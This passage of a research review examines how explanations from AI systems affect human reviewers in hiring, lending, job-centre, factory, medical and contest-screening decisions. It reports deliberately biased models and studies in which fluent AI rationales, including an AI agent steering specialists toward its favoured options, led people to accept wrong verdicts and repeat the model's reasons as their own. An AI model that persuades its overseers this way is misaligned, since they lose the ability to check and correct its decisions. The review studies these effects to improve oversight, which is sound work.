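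The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding numbers, a task that stood in for job performance. Each also received a loan of play money, saw it triple, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

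The professionals then each chose between two applicants twelve times. 460 worked without an AI, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Both groups with an AI saw explanations based on LIME, in which plus and minus signs showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. A participant with the generic AI could see two minus signs beside "Female". The researchers also warned these participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. They still followed the biased AI as readily as the other group followed the fair one. Because both groups saw explanations, the experiment does not measure the effect of the explanations themselves.

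Participants followed neither the fair AI nor the generic AI very closely. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants differed by two steps, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. This was still enough to change which groups they favored. Without an AI, participants favored women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favored Germans but no longer favored women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

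Human oversight probably reduced the generic AI's bias, since an AI deciding alone would always have picked the applicant with the higher grade. But the participants passed on enough of that bias to reverse their own preference for women. Their stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either the fair or the generic AI as with no AI.

Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time than by deciding for themselves. This probably overstates how useful such a model would be in practice. The researchers trained the models on all 528 applicants without a separate test group, so the AIs had most likely learned from the same people the professionals were judging. An employer's model can't be trained on how current applicants will perform.

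Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest why a visible bias did not provoke more resistance. They saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They believed they were better than an AI at judging a candidate's particular situation, and doubted that it could grade an interview.

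Article 14 of the AI Act relies on people with the final say to limit the risks of high-risk systems. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends that companies monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions and give reviewers data on their performance and possible biases. For example, a company could check whether its reviewers override the model more often for men than for women with similar files, a pattern no single reviewer could see from her own cases.

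### Employment counselors and unwelcome reasons

Explanations also had mixed effects at a public employment service in the European Union. When someone registers as unemployed there, a counselor must rate the risk that the person will still be out of work after a year. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) describes a field experiment in which counselors received a low, medium or high rating from a model with 95 inputs. They could keep or replace the rating, and then reported their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

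The experiment ran in six job centers from October 2019 to June 2020. In three of them, 77 counselors saw only the rating and the risk score. In the other three, 79 counselors also saw six inputs selected by SHAP. In what appears to be the same experiment, explanations slightly raised confidence in the final decision and had a negligible effect on its quality.

That small average may hide opposite effects. The 2022 paper found that counselors became relatively more confident when the explanation listed factors they already considered important. This is confirmation bias, because a factor that matches a counselor's belief is weak evidence of whether the rating is right. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) found that decisions were worse when the explanation included a factor that conflicted with the counselor's belief.

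They suggest the reason is attention. Suppose a counselor believes that a university degree protects people from long unemployment, and the screen lists a degree among the reasons for a candidate's high risk rating. She concentrates on this conflict and gives less thought to the rest of the file, including the candidate's age and work history. She may also read the list as a claim about what causes unemployment, although SHAP describes only how the model reached its rating.

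At the microloan company, by contrast, a surprising reason led assessors to better decisions. The two findings may concern different kinds of conflict. Lu's assessors did well when the model's reasons contradicted each other, a sign that the model may be wrong. The counselors did badly when a reason contradicted their own belief, in which case either the belief or the model could be wrong. An explanation layer could therefore mark inputs that rarely occur together, which a reviewer can investigate without first deciding whether to trust her own opinion.

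The evidence from the job centers has three weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole centers to the two groups, three to each, so local differences could account for part of the result, although the researchers consider this unlikely. They also inferred what counselors believed from their decisions instead of asking them. Finally, many of the candidates were looking for work during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when a model trained on earlier data would probably have been less accurate than usual.

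### Information that only the reviewer has

The clearest way for a reviewer to improve on a model is to know something that is not among its inputs. Suppose a model gives a small business a 30% risk of default. The loan officer visits and sees a signed order from a large customer. If 40% of businesses that repay have such an order, but only 10% of those that default, Bayes' rule gives the new odds of default:

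$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.10}{0.40} \approx 0.107$$

This is a risk of about 10%, so with a cut-off of 25% the officer should now approve the loan. The calculation assumes that the model's inputs do not already reflect the order, for example through rising sales. If they do, she would count the same evidence twice.

The savings bank's advisers had no such information, because they saw only the seven facts that the model used. They could have improved the advice only by using those facts better than a network trained on a million loans. The recruiters were in a worse position, because with the fair AI the only extra facts they had were gender and nationality, which they were not supposed to use. The employment counselors met most candidates in person and could have learned a good deal, but the explanations directed their attention to inputs the model had already used.

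The microloan assessors are an exception, because the AI also had the larger set of facts. They added general knowledge of what those facts mean in a person's life. This knowledge may be harder to rely on than private information, because a better model could learn some of the same connections from more data.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more profit beyond that recommendation when they collected and used more soft information (facts that do not come as numbers in a file). Liu (2026), who discussed the paper at a conference, lists the kinds of soft information they wrote down: the prospects of the business, support from the owner's family, referrals, and explanations for a lawsuit or a gap in cash flow. A lawsuit lowers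 a score whatever the reason for it, so an officer who learns that the owner is suing a customer over an unpaid bill has a good reason to depart from the score.

The data are observational, so the paper does not prove that asking every officer for more notes would raise profits. Officers may collect more information on loans that are easier to judge, or better officers may write longer notes.

An explanation can help here if it shows the reviewer where to look. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that loan officers treat striking figures in a file as red flags and gather more soft information about them. A list of the main reasons for the model's output could prompt the same follow-up. A bank could put a question beside each reason, such as "Why did sales fall in March?", and measure whether officers find facts the model lacks. None of the four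 main experiments tested such a screen.

### Pay and the wish not to know

A reviewer with useful private information may still use it badly. An officer who earns a commission on every loan has a reason to record the signed order and leave out the customer's complaint. In the small-business study, officers added less profit where such conflicts of interest (agency problems) were greater. The bankers and recruiters in the German and Italian experiments had a financial reason to be accurate, but recruiters received nothing for treating men and women equally. If a discriminatory AI predicts performance well, paying only for performance rewards people for following it.

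*Preference for Explainable AI* tests this conflict. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's default predictions. When explanations showed that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most money.

*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the experiment's registration, describes two pay schemes, only one of which tied participants' pay to borrowers' repayment. Participants whose pay depended on repayment still wanted the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. The paper calls this willful ignorance, because someone who has not seen that the AI penalizes women can follow its predictions with a clearer conscience. The avoidance faded when the explanations seemed purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

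In a secondary experiment, participants were also willing to give up explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. If a company puts explanations behind a button, few reviewers may therefore press it, but that alone would not show that the explanations are useless. The participants only acted as loan officers, so professionals who must justify their decisions to a supervisor might behave differently.

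### The model's errors and the outcome counted

The model's accuracy limits how much a reviewer can improve its decisions, but does not determine whether she improves them. The savings bank's AI was wrong about more than a quarter of loans, yet the bankers achieved no net gain. Lu describes the algorithm in his later experiment as already highly accurate, and the assessors' improvement came from a few well-chosen corrections. A reviewer who often overrides such a model will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones.

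The experiments also measured success differently, which explains part of their disagreement. At the savings bank, the banker's involvement led more customers to follow the advice but made no measurable difference to the advice itself. When participants used the Joint Research Centre's fair AI, gender bias fell, but they earned no more than those without an AI.

Outcomes at the employment service are harder to interpret because counselors can change them. If a counselor correctly rates a man as high risk, sends him on a training course, and he finds work within the year, her rating will look wrong in the records. Loan defaults pose the same problem to a lesser degree, since a lender can prevent some of them by offering a smaller loan. Testing predictions that lead to help requires a comparison group in which everyone receives the same help regardless of their rating.

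*Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a registered trial scheduled to run from September 2025 to September 30, 2026, measures lending more completely. Loan officers whose staff numbers end in an odd digit get an AI assistant. The trial tracks both the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, so excessive caution would show up in the results. It also records the officer's and the AI's assessments of each application, along with the final action. If officers record their assessment before they see the AI's, the researchers can measure overreliance and underreliance separately.

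## Factory inspection and medical images, where an explanation can be checked

If an AI's explanation marks a spot on a circuit board where a component should be, an inspector can look and see whether the component is there. A loan officer, however, usually cannot tell from the file whether a risk score is right, even after reading the reasons for it. Two experiments published in 2024, one with factory workers and one with radiologists, compared an AI that marks the suspect region of an image with the same AI without the marks. Both groups were more accurate with the marks, but probably for different reasons.

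### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes one experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland with 48 workers, who had almost 14 years of experience on average. Each worker approved or rejected circuit boards based on images. Of the 200 boards, 28 had a visible defect, such as a missing or wrong component. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison, as in their normal work, and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. A random group of 26 workers also saw a heatmap that colored the regions of the image that looked suspicious.

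In the other experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each examined 50 chest X-rays online, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion, such as a nodule. All the radiologists saw an AI score on the same scale, and 52 also saw a heatmap. The researchers told both groups that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often.

### Two ways to compute a heatmap

The factory AI learns only from pictures of good boards, 50 for each of the four types. It compares a new picture with these using the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images are. For a small patch *x* of the new picture and the matching patch *y* of a good board, the index is

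$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is how much the brightness varies within it, and σₓᵧ is how closely the two patches vary together. The small constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by zero. The index is 1 for identical patches. It falls close to 0 where a component is missing, because the new patch is nearly uniform while the good one has edges.

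The quality score is the rescaled similarity of the whole image. The heatmap colors dissimilar areas yellow to red and similar ones blue. This method can find defects nobody has seen before, but dust or a change in lighting can cause errors.

Healthy chests differ too much for such a comparison. The X-ray AI is a neural network trained on 224,316 images, and its heatmaps come from a method called Grad-CAM. Inside the network are many small grids, and each grid *Aᵏ* records how strongly some visual pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM calculates how much the network's lesion score *y* would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly, and uses the average over the grid's *Z* positions as its weight:

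$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum *H* enlarged to the size of the X-ray. It is brightest where the network's evidence for a lesion is strongest. The bright patch is blurred because the grids are much coarser than the image. Senoner and colleagues also tried two other methods on the eight X-rays that the AI flagged for a possible lesion. These produced similar maps, with average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63.

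The heatmap of a circuit board shows where the board differs from a good one, while the heatmap of an X-ray shows which area influenced the network. The radiologist still has to judge whether that area contains a lesion.

### What the heatmaps changed

The main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of good images that people accepted and the share of defects or lesions that they found. Someone who approved every board would score 50%. The last row of the table is derived from the paper's other figures.

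| | Factory: score only | Factory: score and heatmap | Factory: AI alone | Radiology: score only | Radiology: score and heatmap | Radiology: AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
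| Wrong AI predictions overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | – | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Correct decisions on all images | 93% | 99% | 97.5% | 71% | 79% | 90% |

In the factory, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0. The median error rate fell by a factor of five, and the average fell less, from 11.4% to 3.7%. On average, a worker with the heatmap missed two of the 28 defects instead of five and rejected about one good board instead of eight. Workers took about five seconds per image with or without the heatmap.

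Much of this gain came from workers overriding a very accurate AI less often. If the workers without heatmaps had always followed the AI's score, they would have reached 95.6%, gaining 7 of the 7.7 points. Telling them how accurate the AI was might have achieved part of that gain without any explanation of its scores.

But the heatmap also helped workers find the AI's mistakes, and 19 of the 26 did better than the AI alone. The AI was wrong about only five boards. Workers with heatmaps corrected 126 of 130 wrong predictions, and those without corrected 95 of 110, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps the heatmap helped because the score reduces a whole board to one number. A small defect may leave the score above 90 and still show up as a bright spot on the map. However, five boards cover few of the ways an inspection model can fail.

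The radiologists improved by 4.7 points with heatmaps, with an interval of 1.1 to 8.3. They found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms, about 10 instead of 14 on the 43 clear X-rays. With heatmaps, they followed the AI more often when it was right. They also overrode its errors less often, 50.8% of the time instead of 57.7%, though with only five errors this drop may be chance. Nothing suggests that heatmaps helped them catch the AI's errors. Following the AI more often is enough to explain the gain, because it was right on 45 of the 50 images.

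Whether the radiologists beat the AI depends on the measure. With heatmaps, they were right on 79% of the images, while the AI was right on 90%. But the radiologists had higher balanced accuracy because they found more of the few lesions, which matters because missing a lesion is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

Lesions were also far more common in the study than in practice, where roughly one chest X-ray in 500 shows a nodule. The researchers think this mattered little because both groups saw the same images. But the fraud experiments showed that an artificial rate can change a comparison between groups, so the size of the radiologists' gain is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

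A further test with 430 online workers who had no experience of circuit boards shows that the factory task requires little expertise. They reached 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the AI's score and 87.6% with both the score and the heatmap. With the heatmap, they overrode 79.1% of wrong predictions, up from 65.8% with the score alone. They could compare each board with the reference picture. The researchers did not repeat the X-ray task with lay people because no such picture exists for a healthy chest.

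### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

An AI that is systematically wrong is harder to supervise than one that makes occasional mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the effect of systematic errors on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, the participants came from 13 American states and each judged nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

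Six of the nine cases came with an AI's predictions. In three of these, the researchers used models that they had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians (226) also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray. Unaided, clinicians were right 73% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, a news summary, gives the changes from that baseline:

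| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmap recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that clinicians may not be able to act as a safeguard against flawed AI. The AI Act's rule on human oversight relies on reviewers being able to do this, at least when the system is suitably designed.

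The heatmaps did contain a clue, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). To use it, a clinician had to realize that the colored area was bone, that bone density indicates age, and that the model was therefore judging the patient's age instead of the lungs. Even then, she knew only to ignore the prediction and still had to make the diagnosis herself.

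With the standard model, the heatmap produced a gain of 1.5 points in this study, which looks weaker than the results of the 2024 experiments. Senoner and colleagues suggest that seeing biased explanations may have reduced the clinicians' trust in the good ones. The task also differs, because the cause of respiratory failure depends on the patient's history and laboratory results as well as the X-ray, and a heatmap covers only the X-ray. Neither of the two medical experiments found that heatmaps clearly helped people correct the AI's errors.

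### When checking costs less than solving

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld suggest a reason for such mixed results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem again. In their example of a maze, finding out whether any path leads to the exit takes a long search, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

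The argument can be put as a calculation. Suppose solving a case takes *s* seconds, checking the AI's answer takes *v* seconds, and the AI is right in a share *q* of cases. A person who checks every answer and solves only the cases that fail the check needs an average of

$$v + (1-q)\,s$$

seconds. This is less than *s* when *v* is less than *qs*. If solving takes 60 seconds and the AI is right 80% of the time, the check has to take less than 48 seconds. If the only way to check a risk score is to work through the whole file, the explanation saves nothing.

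Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, explanations led to complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. These are also the only five in which Fok and Weld consider the explanation verifiable. In three others, the person and the AI together did better than either alone both with and without the explanation. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld judged which explanations were verifiable themselves, after the results had appeared. The experiments by Senoner and colleagues are a fairer test because they were published in 2024, after Fok and Weld had set out their account.

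The factory result fits the account well. A worker can compare the marked spot with the same spot on the reference picture in a second or two, and the comparison usually shows whether the board is defective.

The radiologists' result fits this account less well. A radiologist can examine a marked patch and dismiss it, but there may still be a lesion elsewhere. Fok and Weld describe the same limit in the maze, where finding one wrong path does not prove that there is no right one. The account therefore predicts little help in confirming that an X-ray is clear. Yet, judging by the figures, most of the false alarms the radiologists avoided were on X-rays that the AI had also rated as clear. Perhaps seeing that the most suspicious area was harmless reassured them, in which case they partly checked the AI's answer and partly trusted it.

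An explanation can expose a fatal flaw, such as a lung-cancer model's reliance on a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld expect this to help only rarely, because an AI often gives a wrong answer for a plausible reason or a right answer for a bad one. The results with the biased models fit that prediction. The highlighted bones made the flaw visible, but most clinicians who saw them apparently did not recognize it or did not know what to do about it.

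On this account, fidelity matters less than in Rudin's argument for transparent models. A path through the maze is useful even if the AI found the exit another way. This holds for a reviewer deciding one case, but not for a refusal notice, which by law must give the reasons the lender actually used.

### The same test on a loan application

The applicant from the section on American refusals had high debt and a missed payment, and the model estimated her risk of default at 50%. The table compares what a reader can check using an explanation in her case and in the experiments.

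| Case | What the explanation marks | What the reader can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit board | A spot that differs from a good board | Whether the component is there | Very little |
| Chest X-ray | A patch that raised the lesion score | Whether the patch looks like a lesion | Lesions elsewhere |
| Respiratory failure | An area that raised the pneumonia score | Whether the lung looks infected there | Causes that show in the history or laboratory results |
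| Loan application | High debt and a missed payment | Whether she owes the money and missed the payment | Whether she will default |

Nothing in the applicant's file shows that 50% is wrong, and whether she later repays would not show if it was right. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that get the same advice from the AI, but only one borrower repays. If reviewers should follow an AI only when it turns out to be right, they should have followed it for one borrower and not the other, even though the applications were identical. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the AI was likely to do better than the person, given the information available.

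A forecast can be checked only across many cases. Of 1,000 applicants with a predicted risk of 50%, about 500 should default. A model validator can check this against past loans, but a reviewer has only one file. The fraud analysts gained nothing measurable from attributions, which is what we would expect on this account.

The microloan result is harder to reconcile with the claim that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. Explanations helped the assessors reach a lower default rate than the AI alone, even though the assessors could not verify that a borrower would repay. Their longer files did let them test the model's reasons against other facts. The claim is therefore probably too strong, and being able to test a reason may be enough for an explanation to help.

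### Medical studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer medical research supports the account's pessimism about most explanations more than its claim about verifiable ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%). In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of the pixels that influenced it. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Such a map shows what affected the model, which may not be enough to confirm a diagnosis.

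*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* provides more direct support. In this 2026 experiment, people judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, and the AI's recommendation was correct for 18 images and wrong for six. The study presents its eye-tracking data as evidence that verifiable explanations encourage people to check the image itself. But the wrong advice always came with the same six images, so the difficulty of those images could explain some of the differences in results between right and wrong advice. People can also look at the evidence and still misjudge it.

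Doctors seem to like explanations they can check. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who gave the best ratings for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability to a box around the suspect area combined with a written report. However, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across all the types of explanation tested, so a busy doctor may not check a diagnosis even when a box makes that possible.

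*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, includes 87 studies that compared people with and without AI, of which 76 reported positive outcomes. Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The review found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both positive and negative effects. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) varied the amount of explanation given to 28 clinicians in a breast cancer experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*. More explanation did not always improve trust or accuracy.

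### From images to records and text

To get the factory's results with customer records, a company has to find something in those records that a reviewer can check quickly. Attribution alone may help the reviewer least in the cases where she most needs help. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* (2025) studied a model that predicts how much of a brain tumor surgeons will remove. For patients on whom the model was both unsure and wrong, the SHAP explanations showed many small influences and no single factor that stood out, which gives a reviewer no obvious place to start.

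Facts are easier to check than forecasts. A link from "missed payment" to the account statement, like the source links on the goodwill screen, lets a reviewer check that one input, just as a reference picture lets an inspector check a spot on a board. The reviewer can use the link to catch errors in the data, but not errors in how the model weighs correct data.

With text, whether a person can check the AI's answer depends more on the question than on the format of the explanation. Fok and Weld compare two cases in which the AI highlights a passage. If someone asks where Einstein was born, one highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify the answer. If the question is whether a film review is positive, highlighted praise is not enough, because the reviewer may go on to condemn the film. An insurer faces both kinds of question. A highlighted clause can show that a policy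 covers water damage, provided that no exclusion elsewhere removes the cover, but highlighted words in a claimant's letter cannot show that she is honest.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a 2025 study of people without medical training who read radiology reports, found more favorable results for text explanations. They reduced readers' errors both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The study attributes this to self-monitoring, meaning that the explanations prompted readers to question their own judgment. If that is correct, an explanation can help without proving the answer, though professionals with a routine may react differently.

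Text can also make wrong advice more convincing. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations, heatmaps and a combination of both in a medical decision system, and found that the written ones led to overreliance. When the AI's advice was wrong, even an explanation with correct content misled people into agreeing with the advice. A reader who confirms that a sentence accurately describes a shadow on an X-ray may also accept a false diagnosis drawn from that shadow, so the screen should make clear whether she has checked the description or the diagnosis.

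## Written rationales from language models in an innovation contest

A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any recommendation, right or wrong. Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington tested how such justifications affect people who make the final decision. They had 228 evaluators screen innovation contest entries without AI help, with a language model's verdict, or with the verdict and a written rationale. Evaluators who saw the rationale accepted more of the model's rejections, including wrong ones, and their decisions were no more accurate.

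### Screening 48 health proposals

MIT Solve, which supports social enterprises, received 531 entries to its 2024 contest on health equity. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) drew 48 of these at random for *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. Evaluators decided whether each entry should go on to the judges, and rejected any that failed even one of five criteria. Solve's staff consider three of the criteria objective: whether the team has at least a prototype, addresses the contest's question and uses technology. They consider the other two subjective: whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve a judge's time.

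Seventy-two of the evaluators were staff, judges or others connected with Solve, and 156 were students. Each evaluator worked in two of the three arms, and an on-screen timer counted down two and a half minutes per entry.

The researchers gave GPT-4 a separate prompt for each criterion, with examples of Solve's past decisions. The model answered each with a rationale of about 200 words and a percentage chance that the entry met the criterion. An entry passed if it received at least 75% on every criterion. The researchers chose this threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, to screen out more than half of the entries. The model passed 20 of the 48.

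### How often evaluators agreed with the model

| Entries | Working alone | With the verdict | With the verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| The 28 that the model rejected | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| The 20 that the model passed | 78% | 88% | 88% |

Evaluators who didn't see the model's verdict agreed with it about half the time. Seeing the verdict raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and adding the rationale raised it by only 2 more. All of that 2-point increase came from entries the model had rejected.

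The effect was larger when the model rejected an entry on a matter of opinion. Evaluators then followed the model 12 points more often with the rationale than with the verdict alone. When the model rejected an entry on an objective criterion, the rationale made no significant difference. Solve's own people reacted the same way as the students. Evaluators can check an application for a prototype, but nothing in it settles whether the entry is "good enough", so the rationale had the most influence on judgments that were hard to check.

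### Good entries that evaluators rejected

Agreement does not show who was right. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a summary of the research by the consultancy Okoone, reports that the team compared the evaluators' decisions with four experts' judgment.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, the 2025 conference version by Lane and colleagues, reports that evaluators who saw an AI verdict, with or without a rationale, made better decisions than those working alone. Adding the rationale did not improve decisions further. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later version in which the verdict alone improved decisions but the verdict with a rationale did not. Neither version found a benefit from adding the rationale, but they differ on whether it canceled the benefit of the verdict.

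The later version also reports that rationales "substantially" increased the number of good entries that evaluators rejected. Charles Ayoubi, a member of the team, gives figures in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When the model wrongly rejected an entry that the experts rated highly, evaluators who saw only the verdict overrode it 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw the rationale.

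These figures probably concern only a few entries. Across all 28 entries that the model rejected, the rationale reduced overrides by about 5 percentage points. A 40-point drop on the wrongly rejected entries would account for that whole reduction if there were three or four of them, about one eighth of the 28. If there were more, evaluators with the rationale must have overridden correct rejections more often than those without it, which seems unlikely. This estimate is rough because it combines round numbers from an interview with figures from an earlier version of the paper. If it is about right, the tripling depends heavily on the peculiarities of a few entries.

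Rationales also led evaluators to let fewer weak entries through, according to Okoone. That is probably a poor tradeoff in this contest, because the judges can still turn down a weak entry at the next stage but never see a good one that an evaluator has rejected.

### Why a rationale can replace checking

The researchers think evaluators accept a persuasive text instead of doing their own check. A coherent argument can make readers feel they understand a decision when they have only read a justification of it. In the 2025 version, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators followed the model more when its rationales were more persuasive and more consistent across the criteria. Consistency is weak evidence of correctness here, because one model wrote all five rationales and could repeat the same mistake in each.

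Time pressure probably contributed to the effect, which Lane and Boussioux connect to the high mental load of rapid screening. Five 200-word rationales take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but evaluators had two and a half minutes for everything. They took equally long in all three arms, so any time they spent on the rationale left less for the application. People with an hour per case might use the same text differently.

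When the model rejected an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked around more overrode the rejection more often, especially if they had the model's rationale. They may have treated the rationale as a list of claims to check, or they may have disagreed from the start and searched for evidence to support their view.

Rejections may be especially persuasive because people tend to give negative information more weight than positive. Rejecting a proposal also commits no money, and the rationale provides a ready justification for the rejection.

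Such ready-made reasons can end up in the company's records as the reviewer's own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis work through a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each of four analytical choices, the agent favored one of two defensible options, picked by coin flip. The specialists chose the favored option 86% of the time. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A bank that asks reviewers to write down their reasons after reading a model's rationale may therefore just be recording the model's reasons again.

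### Reasons on both sides, and other alternatives

The researchers propose three designs for future tests. A system could show reasons for accepting the proposal beside reasons for rejecting it, flag when the model's uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, or display an explicit invitation for the reviewer to disagree.

Giving reasons for and against an entry would at least ensure that an evaluator reads a case for it before rejecting it. But a language model can write equally fluent cases for and against a plainly weak entry, which could make an easy decision look difficult. The evaluator would also have more to read. A company could limit each side to two claims with links to the application.

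Tentative evidence favors a statement of uncertainty over a rationale. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports on experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. People recovered from the AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time when they saw a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when they saw only the model's estimated probability of being right. The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026 they revised the paper and reported that differences among the four kinds of support fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). They now conclude that no kind works best for every task.

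MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool Solve adopted that gives each application a percentage probability of advancing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". The "To Review" group is a review band like the bank's. But percentages from a language model need testing first. Lane and colleagues warn that GPT-4's percentages in the experiment were not true probabilities, and that the same entry could get a different one on another run. Solve could check whether about 80% of the past applications that the tool rated at 80% advanced.

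The researchers also suggest that written rationales could be useful in fraud detection and compliance, where a company may want more cautious decisions. This is a weak reason to use them. The fraud experiments showed that declining honest customers is costly too, and a company that wants more refusals can lower the model's cut-off and measure the increase.

### Two ways to build a written rationale

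One way to produce a written rationale is to have a conventional model compute the score, use SHAP to divide the score among the inputs, and have a language model turn the result into sentences. The Singapore bank OCBC writes its money-mule alerts this way. The language model cannot change the decision, and the bank can find errors in the text by comparing it with the SHAP values.

The other way is to have a language model both decide and explain, as GPT-4 did in the contest. Such a model can also read letters and business plans, which do not fit into a table. But it produces no separate list of attributions to compare its explanation with.

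In this design, the order of the output matters. If the model decides first, the explanation cannot have influenced the decision. If it writes its reasoning *r*, then the explanation *e*, and then the decision *y* on application *x*, the probability of the whole output is

$$P(r, e, y \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\; P(e \mid x, r)\; P(y \mid x, r, e)$$

In the last term, the decision can depend on the explanation but also directly on *x*, so the model may base its decision on a detail of the application that the explanation leaves out. This order therefore makes a faithful explanation possible but does not guarantee one.

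Asking a language model for an explanation can also change its decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) had language models make risky choices with no explanation, with a one-sentence explanation, or with full mathematical reasoning. With the one-sentence explanation, most conversational models chose more like a perfectly rational decision-maker. The longer reasoning often made their choices less rational than the one-sentence explanation did. A company that measures a model's accuracy without explanations and then turns them on has not tested the model in the form it uses.

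### Training a model to explain mortgage decisions

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) train one language model to decide on mortgage applications and explain each decision to both the loan officer and the applicant. The officer gets a concise account of the risks, and the applicant gets a polite explanation in plain language. They call the method LEXMA and apply it to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The data are American mortgage applications that lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, including whether the lender approved each one.

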